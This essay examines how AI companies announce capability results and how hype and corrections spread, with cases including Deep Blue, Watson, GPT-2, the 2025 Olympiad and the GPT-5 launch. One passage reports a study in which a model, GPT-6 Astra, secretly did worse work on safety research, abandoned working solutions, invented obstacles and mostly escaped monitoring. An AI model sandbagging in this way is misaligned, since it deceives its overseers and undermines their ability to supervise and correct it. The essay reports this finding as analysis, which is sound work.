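Critics are sometimes right to change the test. In 1958 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. Deep Blue won by examining about 200 million positions a second and using chess knowledge that experts had helped to build in. It could do nothing but play chess. Its victory showed that a machine can play superb chess without general intelligence, so both boosters and critics had misjudged what chess measures.

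Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had made the same mistake as a sceptic. In 1979 he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might prefer discussing poetry to playing chess. When Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. Changing his standard after the result looks suspicious, but he did it openly and had a good reason, since anyone could confirm that Deep Blue was useless outside chess.

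No result could count against the objection "it is only computation", because that objection applies to every possible program. But if a critic says that a system has merely memorised its answers, new questions can test that claim. If the system answers them correctly, the critic should concede the point before proposing a harder test.

Critics can also avoid suspicion by choosing the test in advance, as Bloom did with his list of ten important Erdős problems. Boosters need to do the same, since Simon also changed the standard when he declared his predictions successful without mentioning the deadline.

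### Watson and GPT-2

By the 2010s, companies were making many of the most prominent announcements, and some broke rules to make them. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark in 2015 to support its marketing.

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television. The result was sound, and IBM soon began promoting Watson for medicine and worked with leading hospitals on cancer treatment. But quiz questions have known answers, usually somewhere in a reference text, while oncologists work with incomplete records and patients who have other illnesses, and often have no agreed best treatment to follow.

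Watson's problems in medicine did not cast doubt on its *Jeopardy!* win. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients, according to a university audit. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from the system, which doctors had trained partly on invented patients. Studies that favoured Watson often measured how closely it agreed with doctors. In one Indian study its recommendations matched those of a hospital's specialists in 93% of breast cancer cases, which shows that it could reproduce their choices but not that patients would live longer. IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business in 2022.

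In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued any text a user gave it. OpenAI published a paper and samples but released only a small version of the model, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. Outsiders therefore could not test the full model. OpenAI's label on the most famous sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, said that it had taken ten tries, but few people who shared the story mentioned this.

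Some researchers called the decision responsible, and others called it a publicity stunt or complained that they could not check the results. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, built with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its own full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone with suitable hardware could then check how often the model produced something as good as the unicorn story. The worst fears had not come true, but only nine months had passed, and later models wrote far more convincingly.

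### What is new

Disputes now move much faster. Dreyfus published his critique eight years after Simon's lecture, and Papert replied two years later. In 2025 Bloom corrected Weil's post about the Erdős problems within hours.

AI announcements also involve far more money now. By Dreyfus's count, five US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over a decade, and the Navy's perceptron was to cost $100,000. AI investment is now on the scale of a national economy, so a misleading announcement can affect many more people's money.

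The public can now try many AI systems. In 1958 a sceptic needed time on a $2 million computer to test the perceptron. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an account has often been enough, though companies still announce results from models they have not released.

Researchers also address the public directly. Rosenblatt's claims reached most people through a Navy press event and a newspaper, but Bubeck and Weil posted theirs on X. No editor asked them to clarify what they meant by "found", and Bloom could reply in front of the same audience.

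## Why do AI companies announce results the way they do?

When an AI company announces a result, it may be trying to reach investors, job candidates, customers, rivals and governments at once. Most of these readers will remember a phrase such as "gold medal" without reading about the test setup. A company's motives help explain which results it publishes, when it does so and how it words them, but they do not show whether a result is true.

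### What a company can gain

AI companies spend heavily on models long before the models pay for themselves, so they need investors who believe that today's results will lead to something much bigger. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that it was raising $40 billion, under the title "New funding to build towards AGI". Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that vagueness helps this kind of fundraising. Nobody can show that a promise about an undefined future has failed, and a company whose technology has no fixed purpose can replace an unmet promise with a new one. The paper relies on public statements by industry leaders, so it is better evidence of what they promised than of what persuaded investors.

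An error in an announcement can also hurt a company's market value. In February 2023 Google advertised its chatbot Bard with an answer that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day Reuters reported the mistake.

Companies also use research results to attract customers. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Alexander Wei of OpenAI said in his posts about the result that GPT-5 was coming soon, but that it was not the model that had earned the score. Google DeepMind promised a version of its system to selected testers and then to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan.

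Few people can build these systems, so companies also compete for staff. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told employees in a memo that superintelligence was coming into sight. He introduced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and listed researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Some companies start recruiting much earlier. At the 2025 Olympiad, several presented their work to the teenage contestants, and Wei mentioned in his posts how many former contestants worked at OpenAI.

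A company can also use a result, even a competitor's, to support a request to government. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote to the White House that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that America's lead in AI was narrow and shrinking. In the same letter, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material.

The first company to announce a result usually gets the most attention. "Miss the moment, lose the narrative," one commentator wrote on X after OpenAI published its Olympiad score two days before Google DeepMind did.

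### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

At the contest on Australia's Sunshine Coast, each student had two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. A gold medal required 35 of the 42 points. According to Scientific American, only 26 of the 630 students scored higher than the two AI systems. Critics mostly accepted the scores and argued about the procedure.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
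|---|---|---|
| Score | 35, for problems 1 to 5 | 35, for problems 1 to 5 |
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July, just after the closing ceremony | Monday 21 July |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists, working for OpenAI's own test | IMO coordinators, the people who mark the students' papers |
| System | An experimental general-purpose language model | A version of Gemini with extra mathematical training, a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints |
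| The organisers' request, as the company described it | Wait until after the award ceremony | Wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their recognition |

Google and OpenAI had dealt with the organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) differently. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a blog post that reproduces many of the statements, quotes the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin. According to Samin, companies that were cooperating with the IMO met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. OpenAI was not one of those companies. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the organisers had emailed about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, a formal proof language. OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and Brown said that nobody then offered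 it an ordinary-language version. Before publishing, OpenAI spoke to an IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the ceremony.

OpenAI waited until the students had received their medals, but a volunteer grader complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that its post appeared within an hour. At dinner that evening, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark their model's solutions on the spot. Joseph Myers, who was at the closing party, gave the organisers' side in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users. With permission from the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, he reported that the jury and coordinators generally felt such early announcements were "rude and inappropriate". The coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week.

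Hassabis said that Google DeepMind had respected the board's original request and now had permission to publish. It still published a week before the agreed date, and Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reports that Google moved its announcement forward. On this evidence, OpenAI broke no agreement, because it had not made one, but it could have found out what the organisers wanted. A person involved in the arrangements told Samin that OpenAI could probably have joined the 16 July meeting if it had contacted them beforehand.

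Google DeepMind's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), emphasised the official grading. The volunteer grader objected to any claim of official grading, since asking a few individual coordinators is different from submitting work through the IMO's full process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes that process, in which coordinators use confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and compare their decisions with colleagues. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, so its score, unlike OpenAI's, had official backing even if the marking differed in some details. Both companies posted their proofs for any mathematician to check, though some readers found OpenAI's hard to follow.

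Official grading covered only the answers. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* quotes Dolinar saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power and any human involvement. Luong and Lockhart ended their announcement with a similar note. Terence Tao explained why this mattered by imagining a human team whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give the students several days per problem, let them work together, submit only the best of their six answers, or withdraw quietly if none was good. Students who could not reliably win bronze under the normal rules might then win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest.

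The blog post accepts Tao's objections but says nearly all teenagers would still score zero even with most of that help. The objections matter mainly when comparing AI systems with each other or with the students. The published answers did show that an AI system could write such proofs.

Even a perfect procedure would not have made the contest very informative that year. Two weeks later, the research group Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. The companies had raced to announce a result that was little help in judging how far their systems had improved.

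The argument affected planning for another contest, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). When an IOI committee discussed inviting AI companies that month, one member cited the "immense backlash" at the IMO as a warning, according to IOI's *IC 2025 Jul Minutes* (2025).

In 2026 the IMO's rules for AI entries appear to have been stricter. The Chinese company Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, worked to a deadline without human intervention and sent their answers to the organisers for grading, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Xiaohongshu and Huawei both announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, named Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote, as the first, while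 AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reported the two companies' results together. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, then posted that four more models had scored a perfect 42 in his own test. One was from Anthropic, in which his firm has invested.

### What silence can reveal

Companies also decide whether to announce a result at all. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost, buyers should assume the worst when the seller says nothing about it.

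Suppose five AI companies took the same exam and scored 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The public knows the five scores but not which company got which. Any company can prove its own score for free, and people judge a silent company by the average score of all the silent companies.

| Scores of the silent companies | What people assume about each | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | The companies with 80 and 100 |
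| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | The company with 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | The company with 40 |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody |

The companies with the best results publish first. That lowers the average among those that haven't published, which gives the next best company a reason to publish too. Eventually, only the company with the worst results has nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer that its results are the worst because it stays silent.

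The inference is weaker when proving a result has drawbacks. A company may have to pay outside graders, reveal its methods or give strangers access to an unreleased model. Suppose these drawbacks are as bad for the company as losing 15 points. The company with 60 still publishes, because it would keep 45 points, compared with the 40 it would get if it stayed silent along with the other two. But the company with 40 would keep only 25 by publishing and would get 30 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and people can no longer tell it from the company with 20.

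An inattentive audience has a similar effect. Suppose that proof is free again, but half the audience overlooks a company's silence and assumes it has the overall average of 60. The other half correctly infers that the two weakest companies average 30. If both stay silent, the audience's average estimate for each is 45, so the company with 40 has no reason to publish. People made this mistake in a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player could reveal or withhold a number, and another had to guess it. Players often withheld low numbers, and their partners guessed too high.

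The argument also requires people to know that a company has a result to hide. Before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard worried on the Lean forum that nobody knew which companies would enter, or which would stay silent if they did badly. Another mathematician, Patrick Massot, had heard that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof team did not want to compete because it expected a gold medal to surprise nobody and anything less to look like a failure. He added that this might be a bluff. Students cannot hide a bad result, because the organisers publish every student's marks. If the organisers also published a list of AI entrants before the exam, a company's silence afterwards would be much stronger evidence that it had done badly.

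### Words with two meanings

A company that publishes its results can still let readers believe more than it has shown. LaCroix and colleagues call this "strategic polysemy". Many words have several related meanings, which is called polysemy. It becomes strategic when a speaker benefits from different audiences understanding a word differently. An engineer may sincerely use "reasoning" in a narrow sense, and the company still benefits if investors understand it in a broad one.

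In its narrow sense, "reasoning" may mean no more than writing out a chain of thought. In the everyday sense, a person who reasons understands the problem and can usually apply the same skill elsewhere. LaCroix and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI agents "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and can make decisions. A customer may take this to mean that an agent has sound judgement, while an engineer could defend every word as a description of the software.

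The paper's analysis also fits "discovers", which it does not discuss. The word is as ambiguous as "found" was in OpenAI's posts about the Erdős problems, and it can also mean that a model suggested a candidate that people then tested.

The meaning of "superintelligence" varies even more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In July 2025 Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" that would help people reach their goals and be better friends. Someone who knows Bostrom's definition would expect a machine that outperforms every scientist, but Meta could claim to have kept much of Zuckerberg's promise by releasing a very good assistant.

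Technical shorthand such as "reasoning" does little harm among specialists who share a definition, and it saves them from describing a model's output in full each time. It causes confusion when it reaches people who do not know the definition. A company can prevent most of that confusion by saying what the model did. "Wrote correct proofs for five of six Olympiad problems" is only a few words longer than "reasons like a gold medallist".

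### Are warnings a form of advertising?

Frightening claims can promote a technology too. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes at length. He argued that some critics add to the hype by accepting the boosters' prediction of extraordinary change and replacing the benefits with dangers. His targets included journalists and academics, some of whom had won grants to study the risks of technologies that might never work as promised.

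Others have since used the idea to criticize AI companies. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, presents predictions of ruin as something people say when they have a product to sell. If a company warns that its model is dangerous, listeners may conclude that the model is powerful, and therefore worth buying or investing in. Some people accused OpenAI of promoting GPT-2 this way when it withheld the model in 2019, and Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Mythos raise the question of whether it is doing the same.

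Warnings about AI can also help a company politically. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate committee that AI could go badly wrong and proposed that the government license the most capable models. Critics replied that licensing would make it harder for smaller companies to compete. A month later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union in 2022 not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. Altman could want strict rules for future models and lighter ones for GPT-3 without contradicting himself, but the lobbying shows that OpenAI did not welcome every rule that its public warnings might seem to support.

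A warning about AI can be true even if it benefits whoever gives it. People with no AI product to sell have given similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He could be wrong, but his warning is hard to explain as advertising for a company he had just left. To find out whether a warning is true, outsiders have to test the danger, for example by checking whether a model can break into the kind of computer system its developer says it can.

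In April 2025, OpenAI published test results showing that two of its models made more factual mistakes than an older one. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, it reported that o3 gave false information on 33% of factual questions about people and o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Companies would have little reason to publish ordinary faults like these if they released bad news only when it made their models look powerful.

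OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

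Advertising is a poor explanation for the report, because the findings give both customers and governments reasons for concern. Customers pay for a model that does the work they ask for, but this one secretly holds back on work it has ethical doubts about. Governments want to know that a developer can supervise its model, but the report says that OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, that the gap grew during the company's own training and that its researchers did not find the exact cause. Someone looking for criti-hype could still find it here, because a model that behaves this way sounds impressively human.

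OpenAI may still have gained from publishing, since people are more likely to believe a company's good news if it has a record of reporting bad news. The company also chose which findings to release. Outsiders would need a list of all the tests it ran, including those whose results it did not publish, to judge how candid it is overall.

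## How do social media and forums shape belief in a claim?

Most people learn of an AI result secondhand, from sources such as an influencer on X, a news site or a commenter on Reddit. People who retell a claim usually shorten it and often leave out its qualifications. But social media and forums also bring claims to people who can test them, sometimes within hours.

### How a failed test became a milestone

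Yu Tsumura's 554th problem is an exercise in group theory, the study of operations that can be combined and undone. The problem and a solution have been online since 2017. Every element of the group in the problem is built from x, y and their inverses, and the group satisfies xy² = y³x and yx² = x³y. The task is to prove that the group is trivial, meaning that x and y both equal 1, the element that changes nothing.

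A proof needs only a few lines. Rearranging the first equation gives xy²x⁻¹ = y³, so putting x before an even power of y and x⁻¹ after it multiplies the exponent by 3/2. Doing this three times, which amounts to putting x³ before y⁸ and x⁻³ after it, turns y⁸ into y¹², y¹⁸ and then y²⁷. By the second equation, x³ = yx²y⁻¹, and using yx²y⁻¹ in place of x³ turns y⁸ into y¹⁸. So y²⁷ = y¹⁸, and y⁹ = 1. Two steps turn y⁴ into y⁹, so y⁴ = 1 as well. Since y⁴ and y⁹ are both 1, y = 1. The second equation then becomes x² = x³, so x = 1.

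*No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (Frieder and Hart, 2025) reports a test of 16 large language models (LLMs) on that problem in the summer of 2025. Each model had one attempt, and none produced a correct proof. OpenAI's o3, for example, assumed that xyx⁻¹ must be a power of y because xy²x⁻¹ is a power of y. Frieder and Hart wanted to temper the optimism that followed AI's gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They acknowledged that more attempts might succeed and that an unreleased model might already solve the problem. They also expected developers to adapt their models to the problem soon.

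OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, a few days after these tests. The investor Deedy Das later announced that GPT-5 Pro, the most capable version, had solved the problem. Peter Smith then repeated Das's claim in an article on the website AIgazine, but changed or left out several details from the paper.

| Frieder and Hart's paper | Smith's article |
|---|---|
| 60 members of the public reported on Tsumura's website that they had solved the problem | "Only about 60 people had solved" it before |
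| 16 models failed, with one attempt each | It "stumped all previous language models" |
| A solution is online and probably in the models' training data | No mention; GPT-5 Pro "isn't just repeating known proofs" |
| Models will probably solve it soon | "A major milestone" |

The change to the number 60 is the worst because it reverses the meaning. Frieder and Hart mentioned the number, which covers only website visitors who chose to report a solution, while arguing that the problem needs no specialist knowledge. Smith's wording suggests that hardly anyone alive could solve it. Smith opened his article by announcing a milestone and added near the end that the findings still had to "check out under peer review". He did not say how many attempts GPT-5 Pro had made or whether it could search the web. Frieder and Hart had told models with web access not to look up the answer.

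The title *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* had already simplified the result before Das or Smith wrote anything. It covers every language model, although Frieder and Hart had tested only 16, once each. A later paper, *No LLM Aced Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem*, discloses that the problem came from a search through more than 300 group theory problems, few of which caused such consistent failures. The main text of the original August paper does not mention this search. One example is enough to prove that such problems exist, but readers who did not know about the search could easily have taken this one as typical.

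The later paper covers 31 models from 2025 and 2026 and makes the more careful claim that no available model solves the problem "stably", so a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Das and the critics may both have been right, if GPT-5 Pro did solve the problem but could not do so reliably.

### Where exaggeration enters

The best evidence on this question comes from health research. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues published a study in the medical journal *BMJ* of 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper it described and the resulting news stories, 668 in all. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

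| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

One study found that much of the exaggeration in science news, for which journalists usually get the blame, was already in universities' press releases. It could not prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same topics. In a later randomised trial with 312 press releases, Rachel Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2019) found no sign that more careful headlines and claims reduced news coverage.

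The main lesson probably applies to AI as well. Reporters depend heavily on a company's wording when only the company can use the model, and its staff often post publicly, as OpenAI's did about the Erdős problems. But the percentages may be quite different. Sumner's team could measure exaggeration against a peer-reviewed paper, while an AI company may publish only a post or a report written by its own employees. AI claims also tend to be overstated in a different way, for example by treating an exam score as evidence that a model can do a job.

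Critics' claims spread in the same way. In August 2025 many headlines said that 95% of companies were getting no return from generative AI, according to researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 business leaders, and they counted a project as successful only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Few headlines mentioned their finding that staff at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. As with many of the health stories, the broad claim came from the source itself. The report said that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return".

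### Do influencers make research more influential?

AI researchers publish far more papers than anyone can read, so many rely on other people to pick out the interesting ones. *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post links to new papers on X. The study collected papers that the two had shared between December 2018 and October 2023 and paired each with a similar paper from outside that collection. The papers in each pair came from the same year and the same conference or journal, covered a similar topic and had authors of similar prominence.

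The 6,890 matched papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the papers they were paired with. The 955 that Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12 for their pairs. The abstract describes the medians as "2-3 times higher", but 24 is 1.7 times 14. The abstract's figure of more than 8,000 papers appears to be the number before matching, which left about 7,200 distinct pairs.

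Matching can rule out only explanations that the researchers measured. Fame alone, for example, is unlikely to explain the gap if the authors in each pair are about equally famous. The gap could still come from something unmeasured, such as free software that comes with some papers and that other researchers want to use. An influencer who is good at spotting those papers would seem to be causing citations that they would have received anyway. Half of the posts appeared within a day of the paper and 95% within a week, so AK and Komatsuzaki were not simply choosing papers that others had already cited. But they could still have recognised whatever made people cite those papers later.

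Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for this with peer reviewers' scores. They assumed that a post on X does not affect the scores, so any difference in scores between shared papers and the papers paired with them must reflect other qualities. For example, if 60% of shared papers and 45% of their pairs became highly cited, the gap would be 15 percentage points. If 55% and 50% got high review scores, that gap would be 5 points, and the estimated effect of the posts on citations would be 15 minus 5, or 10 points.

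Before this correction, shared papers in the real data were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half. The corrected estimates were smaller but still above zero. They depend on the assumption that hidden qualities affect review scores and citations equally, but free software, for example, might bring a paper many citations while barely changing its review scores. Reviewers may also have seen the posts, which could have influenced their scores.

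A randomised trial avoids most of these problems, because chance decides which papers to promote. Weissburg and colleagues cite two such trials, by Tonia and colleagues (2016) and Branch and colleagues (2023), and neither found a significant effect on citations. But both were in other fields, where researchers use X less than AI researchers do, so AK and Komatsuzaki plausibly did increase citations, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Citations also measure attention rather than belief, since researchers cite papers they disagree with.

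Attention on social media can fade before anyone has checked a result. Shuai, Pepe and Bollen (2012), in *How the Scientific Community Reacts to Newly Submitted Preprints*, followed 4,606 preprints from 2010 and 2011, most of them in physics and mathematics. They found that Twitter users mentioned more than 80% of the papers on only one day, while people kept downloading most of them for over 100 days. Their data included only a tenth of all tweets, so they must have missed some later mentions, and Twitter has changed greatly since.

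### What Reddit users say after a release

The largest study of online reactions to AI releases, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026), collected 668,063 posts made in 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025. It used a language model to find posts that mention an AI system and to label those about a single system as positive, neutral or negative. The labels agreed fairly well with human judgements on a sample of 150 posts.

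Overall, 38% of the labelled posts were negative and 20% positive. For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, and Google's rose a little more slowly. Anthropic's fell from 49% to 27% over two years, while its positive share rose from 20% to 35%. The researchers also compared posts from before and after each release, and the table shows the changes in percentage points.

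| Company | Average change after a release | One notable release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Positive +3.0, negative −4.4 | Claude 4: positive +5.3, negative −10.5 |
| OpenAI | Positive +0.9, negative −0.5 | GPT-5: positive −3.5, negative +10.3 |
| Google | Close to zero | Gemini 2.5: positive +3.7, negative +0.1 |
| xAI | Close to zero | Grok 3: positive +4.2, negative +8.0 |
| DeepSeek | The least favourable of the six | R1: positive −8.1, negative +16.0 |

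Meta, the sixth company, was also close to zero. These numbers measure people's mood, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's R1 had the worst reception, but many complaints were about errors and downtime, because its servers could not handle the demand. Posts that mentioned only R1 rose from 119 to 2,253, and many Reddit users admired the model itself. Claude 4 did well partly because Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, generally available at the same time.

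The reaction to GPT-4o in May 2024 shows how a demonstration can raise expectations. OpenAI showed the model holding a natural spoken conversation and responding to live video, but many of these features were missing or limited at launch. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest rise of any theme in the study. Users were objecting to the wait, and few could judge whether the demonstration had been accurate.

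Reddit users who discuss AI are probably more enthusiastic and technically skilled than the general public, so the results do not measure public opinion. Some of the periods compared were also long, averaging 104 days for Google, which is enough time for other events to change people's mood.

### The launch of GPT-5

In January 2025 a rumour that OpenAI had secretly achieved AGI went viral on X. Sam Altman tried to calm people down by telling them to cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

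By August, Altman was raising expectations himself. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station from *Star Wars*. He compared using the model to talking to a "PhD-level expert" and, at a press briefing, called it "very A.G.I.-like" and a significant step towards AGI. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published by Puck on the day of the release, described the model as closer to an incremental update, though still "a pretty impressive upgrade".

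The reaction online was much harsher. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints about removed features, forced upgrades and declining performance all increased. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so people lost a model they had built into their work, and some felt they had lost a friend. On the first day, the software that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions broke down, so many early users were judging a faulty product. Altman said the breakdown made the model seem "way dumber". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the mood partly recovered after the release of GPT-5.1 in November.

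The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the backlash against GPT-5 had gone too far. In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, he agreed that OpenAI had overhyped the model and botched its release, and that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he considered at least two of its versions the best available of their kind. His title refers to January 2025, when he thought people had overreacted to DeepSeek's R1 in the opposite direction. He worried that policymakers in Washington would now underestimate AI progress.

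Later events supported him, including the results users got on Erdős problems with GPT-5 and its successor, GPT-5.2. Altman's promotion was still misleading. The disappointing launch was evidence against what Altman had promised, but only weak evidence that AI progress had stalled.

### How far corrections reach

A correction has the most effect if it appears while people are still sharing the original claim. On X, users can write a "community note" correcting a post, and X displays the note if enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of these notes from about 40,000 posts on all kinds of subjects. Once a post had a note, people reposted it 46% less than they otherwise would have. Over the post's whole lifetime, the reduction was only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

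Thomas Bloom corrected OpenAI's Erdős claim within hours, and that speed was important. Deleting a post stops it from spreading further but doesn't tell people who already read it that it was wrong. Leaving the post up with a visible correction at least lets later readers see both the claim and the correction.

OpenAI handled its entries for First Proof more openly. First Proof is a set of ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published. In February 2026 OpenAI posted its model's attempts and said the one at problem 2 was probably correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, it said it no longer thought so, but it still thought at least five other attempts had a high chance of being correct. Outsiders could find the error because OpenAI had published full proofs rather than a score.

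### Forums as places of checking

Hacker News is a discussion site that the start-up investor Y Combinator runs for programmers and other technology enthusiasts. Its users vote on links and comments, and a thread about a new model often includes people who have already tried it on their own work. These users can quickly notice a missing baseline or a feature that does not work as described. But one person's experience is a small sample, and readers may upvote a comment they like without checking it. Y Combinator also invests in AI companies, and some commenters work for them.

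Mathstodon is a social network for mathematicians that can display formulas and allows longer posts than X's standard limit. Terence Tao used it to explain why he objected to comparing AI scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, including details that the phrase "gold medal" leaves out. The site has a much smaller audience than X, so his explanation may reach few of the people who saw the original claim.

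Lean users have a public chat whose members can tell whether a theorem written in Lean matches the one in an announcement, which most journalists need help to judge. Members also share information about how companies behave. In 2025, for example, Joseph Myers used the chat to pass on the Olympiad coordinators' complaints.

Experts on a specialist forum can also explain why a result matters. GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem #1196 in about 80 minutes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. On the Erdős Problems forum, Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed link between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, a kind of random process. He thought this would be useful well beyond the original problem. Kevin Barreto, who also commented, disclosed that he would soon join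 OpenAI. The Decoder used "reportedly" in its headline and said that formal verification was still under way.

Forum members are volunteers who check what interests them, so dozens of experts can examine a claim about a famous conjecture within a day, while a claim about an obscure benchmark may go unchecked. If a thread contains no objections, readers need to know whether anyone qualified has looked at the evidence.

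### Journalists who correct hype

Journalists can spend weeks on questions that forum users stop discussing after a day. In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published a series called "Hype Correction". The magazine's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Hype Correction*, describes the articles. James O'Donnell examined how Altman's words had shaped what people expected from AI. Edd Gent investigated how programmers were using AI tools and whether the tools made them more productive. Alex Heath explained what an AI bubble might look like. Michelle Kim asked whether a chatbot that could pass the bar exam could replace a lawyer. The entry summarizes her answer as "not yet, and maybe not ever".

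Gent's and Kim's articles are the most useful for judging capability announcements because they compare a company's claim with the work it is supposed to describe. But even a careful correction starts to go out of date once it is published. Kim's "not yet" could be accurate for the lawyers and systems she examined in 2025, but "maybe not ever" is a prediction that needs much stronger evidence.

Other people retell corrections too. The blogger JL (2025) reposted the series' opening essay, by Will Douglas Heaven, with an introduction saying that AI's potential "is not currently being realized" and might take a while to emerge. Within weeks, an AI system had produced the first new solution to an Erdős problem to survive scrutiny. JL was writing mainly about the economy, so a mathematical proof does not refute the remark, but the remark would have misled anyone who read it as a statement about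 AI's abilities.

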